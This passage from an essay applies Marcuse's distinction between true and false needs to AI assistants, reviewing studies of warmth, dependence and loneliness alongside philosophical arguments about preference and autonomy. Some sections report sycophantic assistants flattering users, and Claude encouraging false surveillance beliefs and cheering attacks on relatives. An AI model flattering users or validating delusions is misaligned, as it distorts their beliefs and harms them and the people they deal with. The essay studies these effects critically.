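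The office worker's old emails began to seem clumsy to her once she was used to the assistant's. Similarly, people here may have begun to judge their friends against a more attentive assistant, though their friends were no worse than before. Because a product changed the standard, this is better evidence for the theory of retroactive need than a borrowed word. But the change was only a fifth of a point, and Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen topics where flattery could do the most damage because the user was doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. They found no difference in how the groups felt in general.

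In a final study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three assistants, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

This comparative judgment favours sycophancy, but people made it after only three exchanges with each assistant, too few to have changed anyone much. It therefore counts against the simplest version of the culture industry thesis, because most of these people wanted agreement without weeks of training in it. OpenAI likewise found an existing desire for agreement in April 2025. A stronger test would give the same people several weeks with each assistant, in random order, and ask them to choose at the end and again some months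 later.

### Heavy use, loneliness and lasting benefit

In the best-known study of emotional use, a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as by text or by voice, but let them decide how long to spend on it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises findings of this kind, in which heavier users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people.

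Such results can't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. A man who moves to a new city and knows nobody may talk to a chatbot every evening because he is lonely, and he would count as a heavy user even if the chatbot was helping him. *Disrupted Companionship* cites research in which people with fewer friends offline were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company. The chatbot may still be prolonging his loneliness, since he might have joined a club without it.

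One randomised trial found much less to worry about. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those Kirk and colleagues detected. But the comparison with word games is useful because many harmless activities leave people wanting more, so that desire alone is not evidence of domination.

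*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites studies in which AI companions relieved loneliness in the moment, especially for isolated people, and notes that the effects vary with age, habits and how a person usually forms attachments. Averages like those in the larger trials can hide large benefits to some users and harm to others. It is less clear whether the relief lasts. Sharma and colleagues mention a second randomised trial, by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed the advice they got but showed no discernible long-term gain in wellbeing. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no such gain.

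The strongest case for lasting benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot designed as a treatment. In 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Those who used Therabot for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list, and were still ahead four weeks later. The researchers judged it by its users' symptoms, and that choice of measure may matter more than the technology. A general assistant trained to win users' approval has no comparable target.

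### Approval in Claude's conversations

Experiments control what people see, but they involve fairly mild assistants and short periods. Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use of Claude, looking for disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs about the world, gives her value judgments that aren't really hers, or leads her to act against her own values. They call it a potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what she did afterwards.

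The severe forms were rare in the 1.5 million conversations, which came from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software, which accounted for some 40% of all use. This is consistent with the suggestion that the culture industry comparison is weak for code and stronger for advice.

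Another Claude model did the classifying, and Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe, so the figures are best read as rough estimates.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings came only from users who chose to give one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Even so, if users had found this behaviour unpleasant, their ratings should have shown it.

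In some conversations, the distortion seemed to have actually happened: users had acted on AI advice or adopted its value judgments in ways that didn't fit their own values. Approval of these conversations was well below average. This is weak evidence that people see through the product once they have lived with the results, because Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases by looking for regret, in remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low rating adds little information.

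Approval was above average among users who had come to believe something false. Some had become convinced, with Claude's encouragement, that the police or intelligence services were watching them. Most expressed no regret. Their satisfaction resembles Plato's false pleasures because it was real but rested on a mistake. On Marcuse's terms it is closer to an ordinary error than to a false need, because these people wanted the truth about their situation and would presumably have been appalled to learn that they didn't have it.

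Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 requests likely to elicit such answers, had Claude respond to each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to pick the best response from larger and larger batches. Picking more selectively barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor counteracted it. On this evidence, the distorted preferences in the thumbs data had not passed straight into training, though the requests were artificial.

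Users may approve because they judge a conversation by how it feels at the time, in which case they would rate it lower later. Or there may be what Sharma and colleagues call "a robust human desire to defer". People often like someone else to decide, as when a diner hands the menu to a friend who knows the restaurant, and they don't usually regret it. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as a harm in itself. A person who asks an assistant to choose between two job offers may know her own mind and be tired of thinking about the choice.

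If the second explanation is right, and users approve because they wanted to defer, better measurement won't make the approval go away. Marcuse would then ask where the desire to defer came from, since it is much older than chatbots. The two explanations predict different things. People who wanted to defer should still be glad a month later, including some of those for whom the advice turned out badly. Ratings from the time can't show which explanation is right, and neither can remarks in the same conversation, which are all that Sharma and colleagues could see.

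### Whether the new wants are false needs

The experiments bear on Marcuse's three conditions, of origin, judgment and function, to very different degrees.

The best support for the origin condition comes from a trial in which Kirk and colleagues assigned warm assistants at random, so the assistants caused the greater interest in AI companionship that their users showed at the end of the month. The effect was small, and many people already had the want: a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. The condition also requires that a particular interest produce the want. The researchers set the level of warmth in the trial, but companies set it everywhere else. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by about a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was not far from the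 level that made people most attached.

A company that simply releases whichever version people prefer on first meeting would drift toward creating attachment, even if it never set out to. Marcuse wrote of interests that impose needs, and whether an unplanned drift counts as imposing them depends partly on how one reads him. The case for counting it would be stronger if the company knew about these results, profited from the attachment and carried on.

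There is good evidence that assistants have a narrow effect on users' judgment. People whose assistant endorsed them were surer they were in the right and described the assistant as fair. Some of Claude's users adopted false beliefs and thanked it. But Marcuse was concerned with people's view of their whole society. Someone may misjudge a quarrel with her sister and still have a clear view of the housing market. Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect of three weeks of flattery on intellectual humility, the readiness to admit one might be wrong. None of these studies examined whether people with agreeable assistants had become less critical of their employers or government.

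The function condition has the least evidence, and on the reading adopted earlier, a need that doesn't meet it isn't false. On misery, the trials show almost no change in wellbeing and a slight loss of satisfaction with other people. The evidence on aggressiveness is a little stronger. People became less willing to apologise, and in some of Claude's conversations the assistant cheered on attacks against neighbours and relatives with phrases like "kill shot". Both harm the people on the receiving end, but neither shows that wanting an agreeable assistant keeps a social order in place. There is no evidence on toil, because nobody measured how long or how hard anyone worked.

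Some of the findings point away from Marcuse's view that satisfied people become submissive. Suppose a call-centre worker tells a sycophantic assistant that her manager keeps cancelling her breaks, and it agrees that this is outrageous. If the results on quarrels carry over, she will be more convinced that she is right and less willing to smooth things over, and so less likely to submit to her manager.

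She might also do nothing. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had talked a problem over with a sycophantic assistant were more likely to feel they had discussed it enough. The woman may go to bed feeling understood and never mention the breaks to the colleagues who have lost theirs too. The assistant would then be helping her put up with the job, much as Radway worried that romances helped women put up with their marriages.

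Researchers could test which of these happens by giving half the staff of several call centres a sympathetic assistant to talk to after work and the other half a neutral one. Over the following year, they would count how many people in each half complained about their conditions, joined a union, asked for different hours or left. If the sympathetic assistant's users were just as unhappy with the job but did less about it, the result would support Marcuse's critique with evidence he never had for television.

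## The objection that the distinction is arbitrary

Suppose researchers ran the call-centre trial and found that staff with a sympathetic assistant complained less about their cancelled breaks, although they disliked losing them just as much. A sceptic could accept every figure and still refuse to call anyone's need for the assistant false. The staff like talking to it, and nobody has shown why a critic's view of their lives should count for more than their own. The core of this objection is a short argument:

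1. Anyone who calls a felt need false is applying some standard.
2. That standard is either what people now want or something else.
3. If it is what people now want, no felt need is false.
4. If it is something else, it is only the critic's own preference.
5. The distinction between true and false needs is therefore arbitrary.

The objection's first two steps are hard to deny, but the third is wrong as it stands because a person's wants can conflict. Someone may want to check her phone at two in the morning and also want to be a person who sleeps, so her own wants give her grounds for rejecting one of them. This helps Marcuse only a little, because his salesman with the new car has no such conflict, and criticising the salesman requires a standard from outside his present wants.

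The objection therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, which conflates two meanings of "own". Every standard, including a cardiologist's standard for a healthy heart, is somebody's own in the sense that a person accepts and applies it. That doesn't make it a matter of taste, like a fondness for jazz. The sceptic still has to show that nothing except taste supports the critic's standard.

### Wants that come from other people

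One possible standard is where a want came from. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, asked why rich countries still treated higher output as urgent. The usual answer was that people wanted the goods. He replied that if making and selling goods also creates the wants, those wants can't justify making them.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack each morning, giving him a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the goods, however odd. But if he has been cultivating the demons himself, and every purchase stirs them up further, he might wonder whether the answer is "more goods or fewer demons". In an economy, people create wants passively by copying their neighbours, and producers create them actively by advertising. Galbraith concluded that no one could assume people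 were better off when production was higher.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), agreed with Galbraith that most wants are not innate. He thought the exceptions were probably food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he called it a "complete non sequitur" to conclude that a want is unimportant because its suppliers created it. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature and even employ writers to help. By Galbraith's reasoning, literature would be worthless.

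In *Hayek for the 21st Century*, which reprints Hayek's essay, DiLorenzo (2025) calls the essay "a complete demolition" of Galbraith's system. It does refute one of Galbraith's claims, that a person's wants "cannot be urgent if they must be contrived for him". Galbraith's evidence was that nobody has to tell a hungry man he needs food. But a man with dangerously high blood pressure urgently needs treatment, even if he feels well until a nurse tells him about it.

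The objection doesn't defeat Galbraith's narrower claim, which was only that a producer can't justify its output by citing wants that the output created. He allowed that wants could have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" and still be worth satisfying. A teacher asked why children should read Austen usually talks about what the novels offer a reader, not about how the children will want to read them once she has taught them. An AI companion may be defensible in the same way, but its maker has to say what it offers users, and can't just point to the demand for it.

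Hayek also denied that any producer can "determine" what people want. Each firm tries to, but so do its rivals, and their combined efforts are only one of the things that shape people's tastes. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what its customers would want. Assistants don't come close to having that power. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm assistants made people only slightly keener on AI companionship.

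But a company's influence can be objectionable without being complete. Hayek relied on rivals influencing consumers in different directions, whereas assistants have tended to become warmer at the same time. He also thought that the example of other consumers would soon offset pressure from any single producer, but people see much less of one another's conversations with an assistant than of one another's cars.

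The argument from literature doesn't defeat Marcuse's distinction, because he judges a need by what it does as well as where it came from. A taste for Austen that does nothing to keep people toiling or miserable isn't a false need on his account, whoever taught it. But a critic then has to apply his criteria of toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice, and some are harder to apply than others. Researchers can measure toil in hours of work, but before counting injustices they have to decide what people are owed.

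### Facts and values

Ross Fitzgerald (1985), in *Human Needs and Politics*, argued that Marcuse and others use the word "need" to turn an "ought" into an "is". A claim that people need something sounds like a factual description, but what someone needs depends on what she is supposed to become. A theorist who admires ambition will say people need competition, while one who admires kindness will say they need cooperation. People also have cruel propensities, but it sounds strange to speak of a need to be sadistic. Fitzgerald concluded that theorists call a propensity a need when they have already judged it to be good.

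His other target, the political scientist Christian Bay, had tried to avoid this by defining needs in terms of illness. For Bay, a need was any tendency whose lasting frustration leads to suicide, psychosis, severe addiction or something similar. Fitzgerald replied that "health" contains a value judgment too. This applies even to food, since a person on a religious fast may reject the standard of health by which she needs to eat.

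In a 1977 essay that Fitzgerald summarises with approval, the British philosopher Antony Flew made the related charge that talk of people's supposed needs, as opposed to the wants they express, was often the mark of an authoritarian. In *The Philosophy of Freedom* (1989), he complained similarly that "positive freedom" usually turned out to mean behaving "in some approved way", and was no more a kind of freedom than imaginary horses are a kind of horse. He believed that in both cases the speaker passes off a prescription as a description.

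Part of this dispute is about grammar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. Flew, Brian Barry and others hold that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", and that the need's moral importance comes entirely from Y. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to provide one. David Wiggins replied that some needs have a built-in purpose, because they are for what a person must have to avoid harm. For example, it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for.

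The office worker probably needs her assistant to send emails that she now considers good enough, and a week without it would test this. Whether she needs to send emails that good is a separate question. Wiggins's idea of harm doesn't obviously settle it, since a slightly clumsy email rarely hurts anyone.

Marcuse was more open about his values than the charge implies. He stated his basic value judgments in the introduction to his book, and Bhikhu Parekh notes in *Utopianism and Manicheism* that he took the worth of human life as an "absolute" presupposition. He also made his claim to objectivity conditional, writing that the truth and falsehood of needs designate objective conditions "to the extent to which" meeting everyone's vital needs and reducing toil and poverty are universally valid standards. A critic who accepts those standards can then be right or wrong about the facts.

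Many ordinary words also depend on a value judgment. Calling a bridge dangerous presupposes that people shouldn't fall into the river, which is not an engineering finding. Engineers can still show that a particular bridge is dangerous, or that the residents who fear it are mistaken. Similarly, if a critic wrongly said that the salesman was working overtime to pay for his cars, anyone with his payslips and bank statements could correct the mistake.

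Fitzgerald's charge is stronger where Marcuse goes beyond poverty and toil. According to Parekh, Marcuse took his picture of a full life largely from Freud's theory of the instincts, with some important changes. A reader who doesn't share that picture has no reason to accept verdicts that depend on it. Fitzgerald adds that agreement would not help, since agreeing that the world is flat would not make it flat. If he is right, a billion users' approval of an assistant can't validate the values built into it.

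### How a critic could know

In a hostile 1970 book, MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had acquired the right to say what other people's true needs were. He also asked, "How has he escaped the indoctrination which affects others?" (quoted in Fitzgerald). Marcuse had written that society manipulates people "down to their very instincts". If so, it had presumably manipulated his instincts too, and his readers could not tell his insights from the effects of that manipulation.

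One answer is that how someone came to hold a belief doesn't show whether it is true. A woman who learns from an advertisement for nicotine gum that smoking causes cancer has a true belief, even though the advertiser profits from her holding it. If Marcuse says that a society could meet everyone's vital needs with fewer hours of work, economists can check his claim without asking how he arrived at it. But this answer works only for claims that others can check, and nobody can yet check what people would want if they were free.

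A better reply is that nobody has to escape completely, and a remark by MacIntyre himself supports it. In The New York Review of Books in 1969, he said that most people in advanced industrial societies are often confused and unhappy, but often also "hopeful, critical, and able to grasp immediate possibilities of happiness and freedom". If that is true, Marcuse was using an ability that most people around him shared.

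Mardosas (2016), in *Ideologija ir praktinis racionalumas*, finds support for this reply in MacIntyre's later work, which came closer to Marcuse's diagnosis. MacIntyre argued there that modern life is split into separate spheres, each with its own rules. Mardosas thinks this division leaves more room for resistance than Marcuse saw. For example, a warehouse worker who helps run a choir may be used to having a say there and notice that he has none at work.

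However, this reply creates a problem for Marcuse. If indoctrination is total, critics are indoctrinated too. If it is partial, people's answers about their needs are partly their own, and he was wrong to write that such an answer "cannot be taken as their own". A critic may still think a user is mistaken, but she has to treat the user's opinion as evidence and explain why other evidence outweighs it.

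Critics of AI assistants are better placed than Marcuse was to study how a product affects what people want. He had no way to observe people who had grown up untouched by the kind of society he criticised, but many people have hardly used an assistant, and researchers can randomly assign others to different versions. Such a trial can show how an assistant changed people's wants without requiring special insight into their true needs, but it can't show whether those wants are good to have. People with little exposure will also become harder to find as more of them take up assistants.

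### What would count against the charge

MacIntyre thought a rational person must say what evidence would count against her beliefs. A critic of false needs can easily break this rule. When an assistant's users complain, she says they are expressing their true needs, and when they are happy, she says euphoria is hiding their unhappiness.

Probability theory shows why she can't have it both ways. Let $F$ be the claim that a need is false and $C$ the finding that people are content. Then

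$$P(F) = P(F \mid C)\,P(C) + P(F \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

Her confidence before she looks must equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose she starts at 60% and thinks contentment and discontent equally likely. If contentment would raise her confidence to 70%, discontent has to lower it to 50%. If both would raise it, her beliefs are inconsistent.

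A careful follower of Marcuse can avoid this mistake, because pleasure isn't a sign that a need is false under his definition. She can say that neither contentment nor discontent would change her mind, but she then has to name something that would. Marcuse was little help here. He hoped that society's outcasts might one day join forces with its most advanced thinkers, but MacIntyre complained that his theory gave no grounds for predicting whether they would.

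In the case of an assistant, it is fairly easy to say what researchers would have to observe for the charge to fail.

| Part of the charge | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The company's design produced the want | After a year, people with a plain version want an assistant's company or approval as much as people with a warm one |
| The want prolongs toil | Users work the same hours as similar people without the assistant, and ask for shorter hours as often |
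| The want helps misery or injustice to continue | In the call-centre trial, both halves complain, join unions and leave at the same rate, or the sympathetic assistant's users do so more |
| The want makes people more aggressive | The people users quarrel with find them as ready to apologise as anyone else |

A false need must meet both the origin and the function conditions. The charge against the warm design would therefore fail if the plain and warm versions produced equally strong wants, whatever the other results. The case on function would fail only if the results on toil, protest and aggressiveness all went against the critic, because one of Marcuse's evils may be enough to meet the function condition.

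MacIntyre's own view suggests a rival prediction. According to Mardosas, he thought that rising living standards widen people's sense of what is possible and give them new standards for judging what they are owed. By the same reasoning, an assistant that listens patiently might teach a call-centre worker to expect her manager to listen too. Marcuse would expect her to complain less and MacIntyre more, so the trial could count against either of them.

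The critic would have to say in advance how large an effect would matter. If the trial found no effect, she could still reply that the damage takes decades or appears only in society as a whole. She might be right, but until she says how anyone could detect such damage, she has no evidence against this assistant. Companies should meet the same standard. If a company treats high ratings as proof that it meets people's needs, and low ratings as proof that people haven't learned to use the product, no rating could count against its claim.

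### The fear of experts

Fitzgerald's main worry was political. People know what they want but may not know what they need, so a government that promises to serve needs will turn to those who claim to know them. Len Doyal, who defends objective needs, grants much of this in *Thinking about Human Need*, writing that "need" is one of the first words that self-proclaimed authorities have used to justify their power.

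The Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus had lived under such a system. They belonged to the circle around the Marxist Georg Lukács and emigrated in the 1970s after the authorities removed them from their posts. Their *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983) argues that Soviet-type societies were neither capitalist nor on the way to socialism. The party and state apparatus controlled production and decided which needs would count, and people had no free elections and only a limited market in which to express disagreement. If the planners decided that a family needed a two-room flat and no car, the family could join a queue, pay a bribe or go without. Even well-meaning planners would have made serious mistakes, because they had no reliable way to find out that they were wrong.

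People can also have good reasons to put a want ahead of a need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from James Griffin, in which scholars would rather extend their library than buy exercise equipment for their health. An official who always put needs first would buy the equipment, and the scholars could reasonably object that the choice was theirs.

Calling a need false doesn't entitle anyone to suppress it. A doctor can be right that a patient needs an operation and still have no right to perform it without her consent. Marcuse denied any such entitlement when he called any tribunal on needs reprehensible. The fear of experts is a good reason to limit what anyone may do with the distinction between true and false needs, but it doesn't show that the distinction is empty.

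Marcuse gave people more reason for this fear a year later. In "Repressive Tolerance", his essay in *A Critique of Pure Tolerance* (1965), by Wolff, Moore and Marcuse, he argued that free discussion can't bring out the truth in a society that indoctrinates its members. He suggested withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promote aggressive policies, armament, chauvinism, or racial and religious discrimination, or that oppose extending public services, social security and medical care. That would have covered many ordinary opponents of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans that Congress passed in 1965. He admitted that his proposals included "censorship, even precensorship".

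Marcuse wrote that everyone who had learned to think "rationally and autonomously" was qualified to make such decisions, but that in a thoroughly indoctrinated society they would be "a small number indeed". MacIntyre replied that Marcuse was inviting people to repeat part of the experience of Stalinism, in which a minority re-educated a passive majority for the majority's own good. He also warned that people who silence their opponents lose the criticism that might show they are wrong.

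Fitzgerald nevertheless makes the essay sound worse than it is. He says Marcuse thought the revolution required "the dictatorship of an elite over the people". In a postscript from 1968, Marcuse considers such a dictatorship but rejects it in favour of "the struggle for a real democracy". He also says that political privileges for intellectuals might be no worse than rule by politicians, generals and businessmen, so the misreading is understandable.

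Marcuse was uneasy about this. In *One-Dimensional Man*, he called the only possible excuse for an educational dictatorship "weak enough" and asked who would educate the educators. In the later essay, he accepted that no existing government would put his proposal into practice. He admitted in the postscript that it presupposed "the radical goal which it seeks to achieve", because people would already have to be free before they could decide fairly whom to silence for the sake of freedom.

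### Present preferences as a standard

Hayek's argument from literature refutes the theory that any learned want is suspect, but that theory is cruder than Marcuse's. MacIntyre's question defeats only a critic who thinks that indoctrination is total and that she alone has escaped it. A critic still needs a way to tell true needs from false ones, but she can provide it case by case. The fear of experts still serves as a warning about enforcement.

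The objection about values is the hardest to answer. Two people could agree on every fact about the call centre and still disagree about whether calmer evenings at home make up for losing the breaks. By Marcuse's standards, toil and misery matter, but those standards don't settle how much of either a pleasant evening would justify. His distinction is therefore incomplete, but it would be arbitrary only if no reason could favour one answer over another. The sceptic assumed this when reducing every outside standard to the critic's preference.

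Going by what people want now is also a moral standard and needs a defence, even if a sceptic may think it safer. It ignores how a want arose and puts a person's current tastes ahead of the ones she had before a product changed them. The political theorist Alkis Kontos, who draws on Marcuse, argues that an account of human needs is inseparable from a view of human nature. The belief that people are best served by getting what they currently ask for depends on such a view.

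There are good reasons to respect present preferences. People usually know their own lives better than a critic does, and Soviet planning showed what can happen when officials overrule them. But these reasons are weaker when someone else has deliberately shaped the preferences. Fitzgerald ends his article with a line from Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, "I do not want others to want for me." Fitzgerald meant it as a warning against experts who claim to know what people need, but a user could object equally to a company that had taught her what to want.

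## Four proposed grounds for telling true needs from false

A user who objects that a company taught her what to want is assuming a standard for telling true needs from false ones, and a sceptic can ask what justifies it. One answer is that people suffer serious harm when their true needs go unmet. Another is that a want is sound if the person would still approve of it after learning how it arose. Adorno instead asked whether a need defeats its own purpose, and some later theorists would settle the question through fair public argument.

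Three satisfied customers show how much these answers differ. A retired man who lives alone talks every evening to a companion persona, a character with a name and a steady personality that an assistant plays. An office worker now prefers the assistant's prose to her own. A programmer has not written code by hand for a year and doubts that she still could.

### Serious harm

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), the philosopher Len Doyal and the social policy scholar Ian Gough tried to identify needs without first deciding which goals are worth having. People want different things from life, but to pursue any of them they have to be alive and reasonably well, and able to form aims, work out how to achieve them and act. Doyal and Gough therefore treat physical health and autonomy as the two basic needs, and hold that someone who lacks either suffers serious harm. In *Climate Change and Sustainable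 Welfare*, Gough (2014) defines serious harm as a significant impairment in pursuing goals that people value, so feeling anxious or unhappy does not alone qualify.

Doyal and Gough can accept Flew's point that people need things only for some further purpose, because health and autonomy are necessary for almost any purpose. Fitzgerald's believer on a religious fast may reject health as a goal, but she still needs enough of it to finish the fast.

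Needs of this kind don't depend on anyone's attitude. A diabetic needs insulin whatever she thinks of it, Gough writes, while a preference for David Bowie over the Beatles depends on what the listener thinks of them. Tuberculosis likewise disables people in different cultures, however they explain it.

Doyal and Gough derive more practical needs from health and autonomy by asking what contributes to them in every culture. Cuisines vary, for example, but all of them have to supply enough calories. They list 11 of these intermediate needs, including protective housing, economic security and "significant primary relationships". Gough (2003) explains in *Lists and thresholds* that this strict test excluded sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. Each need also has a threshold beyond which having more brings no further benefit.

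In a review of the book, also titled *A Theory of Human Need*, Soper points out that the more a theory sticks to goals everybody accepts, the less it helps with policy. Everyone agrees that people should avoid serious harm, but they disagree about what that requires. Doyal and Gough would settle such disputes by combining scientific knowledge with the experience of the people concerned. This works well for calories but less well for relationships, where researchers would have to say how many a person needs and whether a relationship with a persona counts.

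The retired man needs close relationships. The trials of warm assistants found no gain in users' social health, so it would be rash to assume the persona meets that need. His evenings with it are a harmless want if he also sees his daughter and plays cards on Thursdays, but if he has stopped answering the phone, he may be going without something he needs, even if he feels content.

The programmer has lost a skill that most people never had, so the loss can't be a serious harm in itself. But in Doyal and Gough's account, even minimal autonomy includes understanding what limits the success of one's actions and taking responsibility for them. A programmer who approves code she can no longer judge falls short in understanding and perhaps in responsibility, though her case is far from the mental illness they mainly had in mind. Her economic security is also at risk if she can't earn a living without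 the assistant.

This ground gives almost no verdict on the office worker, because her preference is a matter of taste, like choosing between Bowie and the Beatles. Minimal autonomy does involve seeing one's actions as one's own, and the Claude users who wrote "it wasn't me" about their messages had lost some of that, but one regretted email doesn't amount to a disability.

A longer list of needs would cover more of her situation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose list Gough compares with his own, counts play and the making of "self-expressive works" among the central human capabilities. On Nussbaum's view, a woman who could no longer write in her own voice might have lost something important. A sceptic would find Doyal and Gough's shorter list harder to dismiss as one philosopher's picture of a good life, but its brevity also means that it barely covers relaxing and having fun, the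 first wants among Marcuse's examples of false needs.

### Endorsement after reflection

Marcuse left the final verdict on needs to individuals, once they were free to give their own answer. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to examine people's wants as they are now. In a 1971 essay, he observed that people have wants about their wants. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a want about which desire should move one to act. He held that people exercise free will in "securing the conformity" of their will to these volitions (quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College). The unwilling addict's will isn't free because he can't make it conform to his second-order volition.

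Frankfurt's test detects only inner conflict, so Marcuse's contented salesman passes it. The test also leaves out how his wants were formed, so he would count as free even if a company had given him both the want and his approval of it.

The philosopher John Christman added a requirement about how a desire develops. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions Christman set in 1991 for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

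Christman soon noticed a difficulty with the first condition. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) gives the example of his loving to play the piano but hating the methods of the teacher who taught him. He might have resisted those lessons, yet the love of playing seems to be his own. In his later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the test is therefore what a person thinks of the trait itself, given how she acquired it. The pianist would not disown his love of playing, so it still counts as his own. But if a woman is a devoted revolutionary only because kidnappers once tortured her, and she would disown her devotion on discovering this, it isn't autonomous.

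In Christman's sense, a person disowns a trait when she feels it as a constraint, almost an outside force, and wants to be rid of it. Mild regret is not enough. To be autonomous, she must also be able to change what she rejects. An addict who sees his situation with perfect clarity but can't stop is not autonomous.

This ground is appealing because the critic doesn't have to say which wants are good. It also handles Hayek's example. A reader who learns that a teacher gave her a taste for Jane Austen will probably be grateful, so the taste survives, although it came from someone else.

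But reflection can go wrong. Christman discusses Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue but persuades himself that he feels only a friend's concern, because he is still married and she is family. His feelings are a better guide to him than his reasoning. Reflection can also damage what it examines. A woman who announces that she has been reviewing the value of her marriage may shake it, even if her conclusion was favourable. Similarly, the retired man might give up a harmless comfort out of embarrassment if asked to account for his evenings.

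Asking what someone would think about a need she has never considered raises a further problem. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, finds hypothetical reflection too weak a requirement. Christman had already conceded in 1993 that accidental factors could affect the answer. The retired man, for example, might disown the persona on a sunny morning and defend it the same night. This is a reason to have people actually reflect, more than once, before anyone draws a conclusion.

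### When an assistant helps with the reflecting

Suppose the office worker asks the assistant whether she relies on it too much. It gives a kind and sensible answer, and she decides that she doesn't. Her approval now comes partly from the same source as the taste she was examining. She could examine that approval too, but she would be using standards she also got from somewhere, and a sceptic could question those in turn.

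Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. But months of reassurance could also produce a decisive commitment, so making one doesn't show that she stopped in the right place.

Christman blocks the regress by excluding reflection under distorting conditions, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves little chance to question anything. He describes these as factors that guarantee a particular result. An assistant rarely guarantees a result, and the people swayed by an agreeable one in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues could still have thought otherwise. Christman's condition would exclude an assistant that made questioning it impossible, but it seems to allow one that biases the result slightly every time.

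A more practical response is to use several standpoints that are open to different influences, rather than look for one free of influence. The office worker could talk about her emails with the assistant, with a colleague who still writes her own, and with the friend who receives her apologies. She could also spend a month without the assistant. If she still approves of her new taste after this, no single influence easily explains her approval. If she approves only when the assistant explains the taste to her, she has reason to distrust that approval. Christman makes this easier by asking people to examine one trait at a time, so she can judge her taste in emails by the other things she cares about.

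The experiments on sameness show a limit of this method, which works because the colleague and the friend see the matter differently. If everyone she knows writes with similar assistants, their agreement is weaker evidence, and a second opinion from a rival company's model may not add much.

By this standard, the verdict on the retired man depends on how he would react to learning that the company made the persona warmer because people who met a warm one came back more often. If he feels tricked and wants to be free of it, his want is suspect. But he might reply that the landlord of his local pub is also friendly for business reasons, and go on enjoying his evenings.

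The office worker would learn that six months of use had changed her standards, and that strangers had helped set them by choosing between pairs of answers. She would probably keep her taste for ordinary messages, though she might recoil when she reread the apologies. Unlike the serious harm test, reflective endorsement can therefore be used to judge taste.

Many programmers would endorse the change because they found the typing tedious. This one may have gone into the work because she loved solving problems by hand. If she now dislikes depending on the assistant, and her deadlines leave her no time to recover the skill, she is in a milder version of the unwilling addict's position, since she knows what she would change but can't change it.

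Reflective endorsement can thus give opposite verdicts on two people with identical habits, which is reasonable if the test is meant to show whether a want is a person's own. But it also ignores effects on other people, which is less satisfactory. Marcuse's salesman could learn everything about how manufacturers shaped his love of cars, endorse it, and still enjoy it at other people's expense.

### Needs that defeat themselves

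The Los Angeles seminar of 1942 considered another approach. *Wie die Milch ins Glas kommt* (Kuppe, 2024) traces the seminar to a speech that May by the American vice-president, Henry Wallace, who said it was technically possible for everyone in the world to have enough to eat. The seminar ran through July and August, according to Dumbadze's *The Changeability of Needs, the Tenuous Perseverance of Love*. *Introduction to ‘Theory of Needs’* notes that the participants constantly referred to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which everyone lives in comfort but without freedom.

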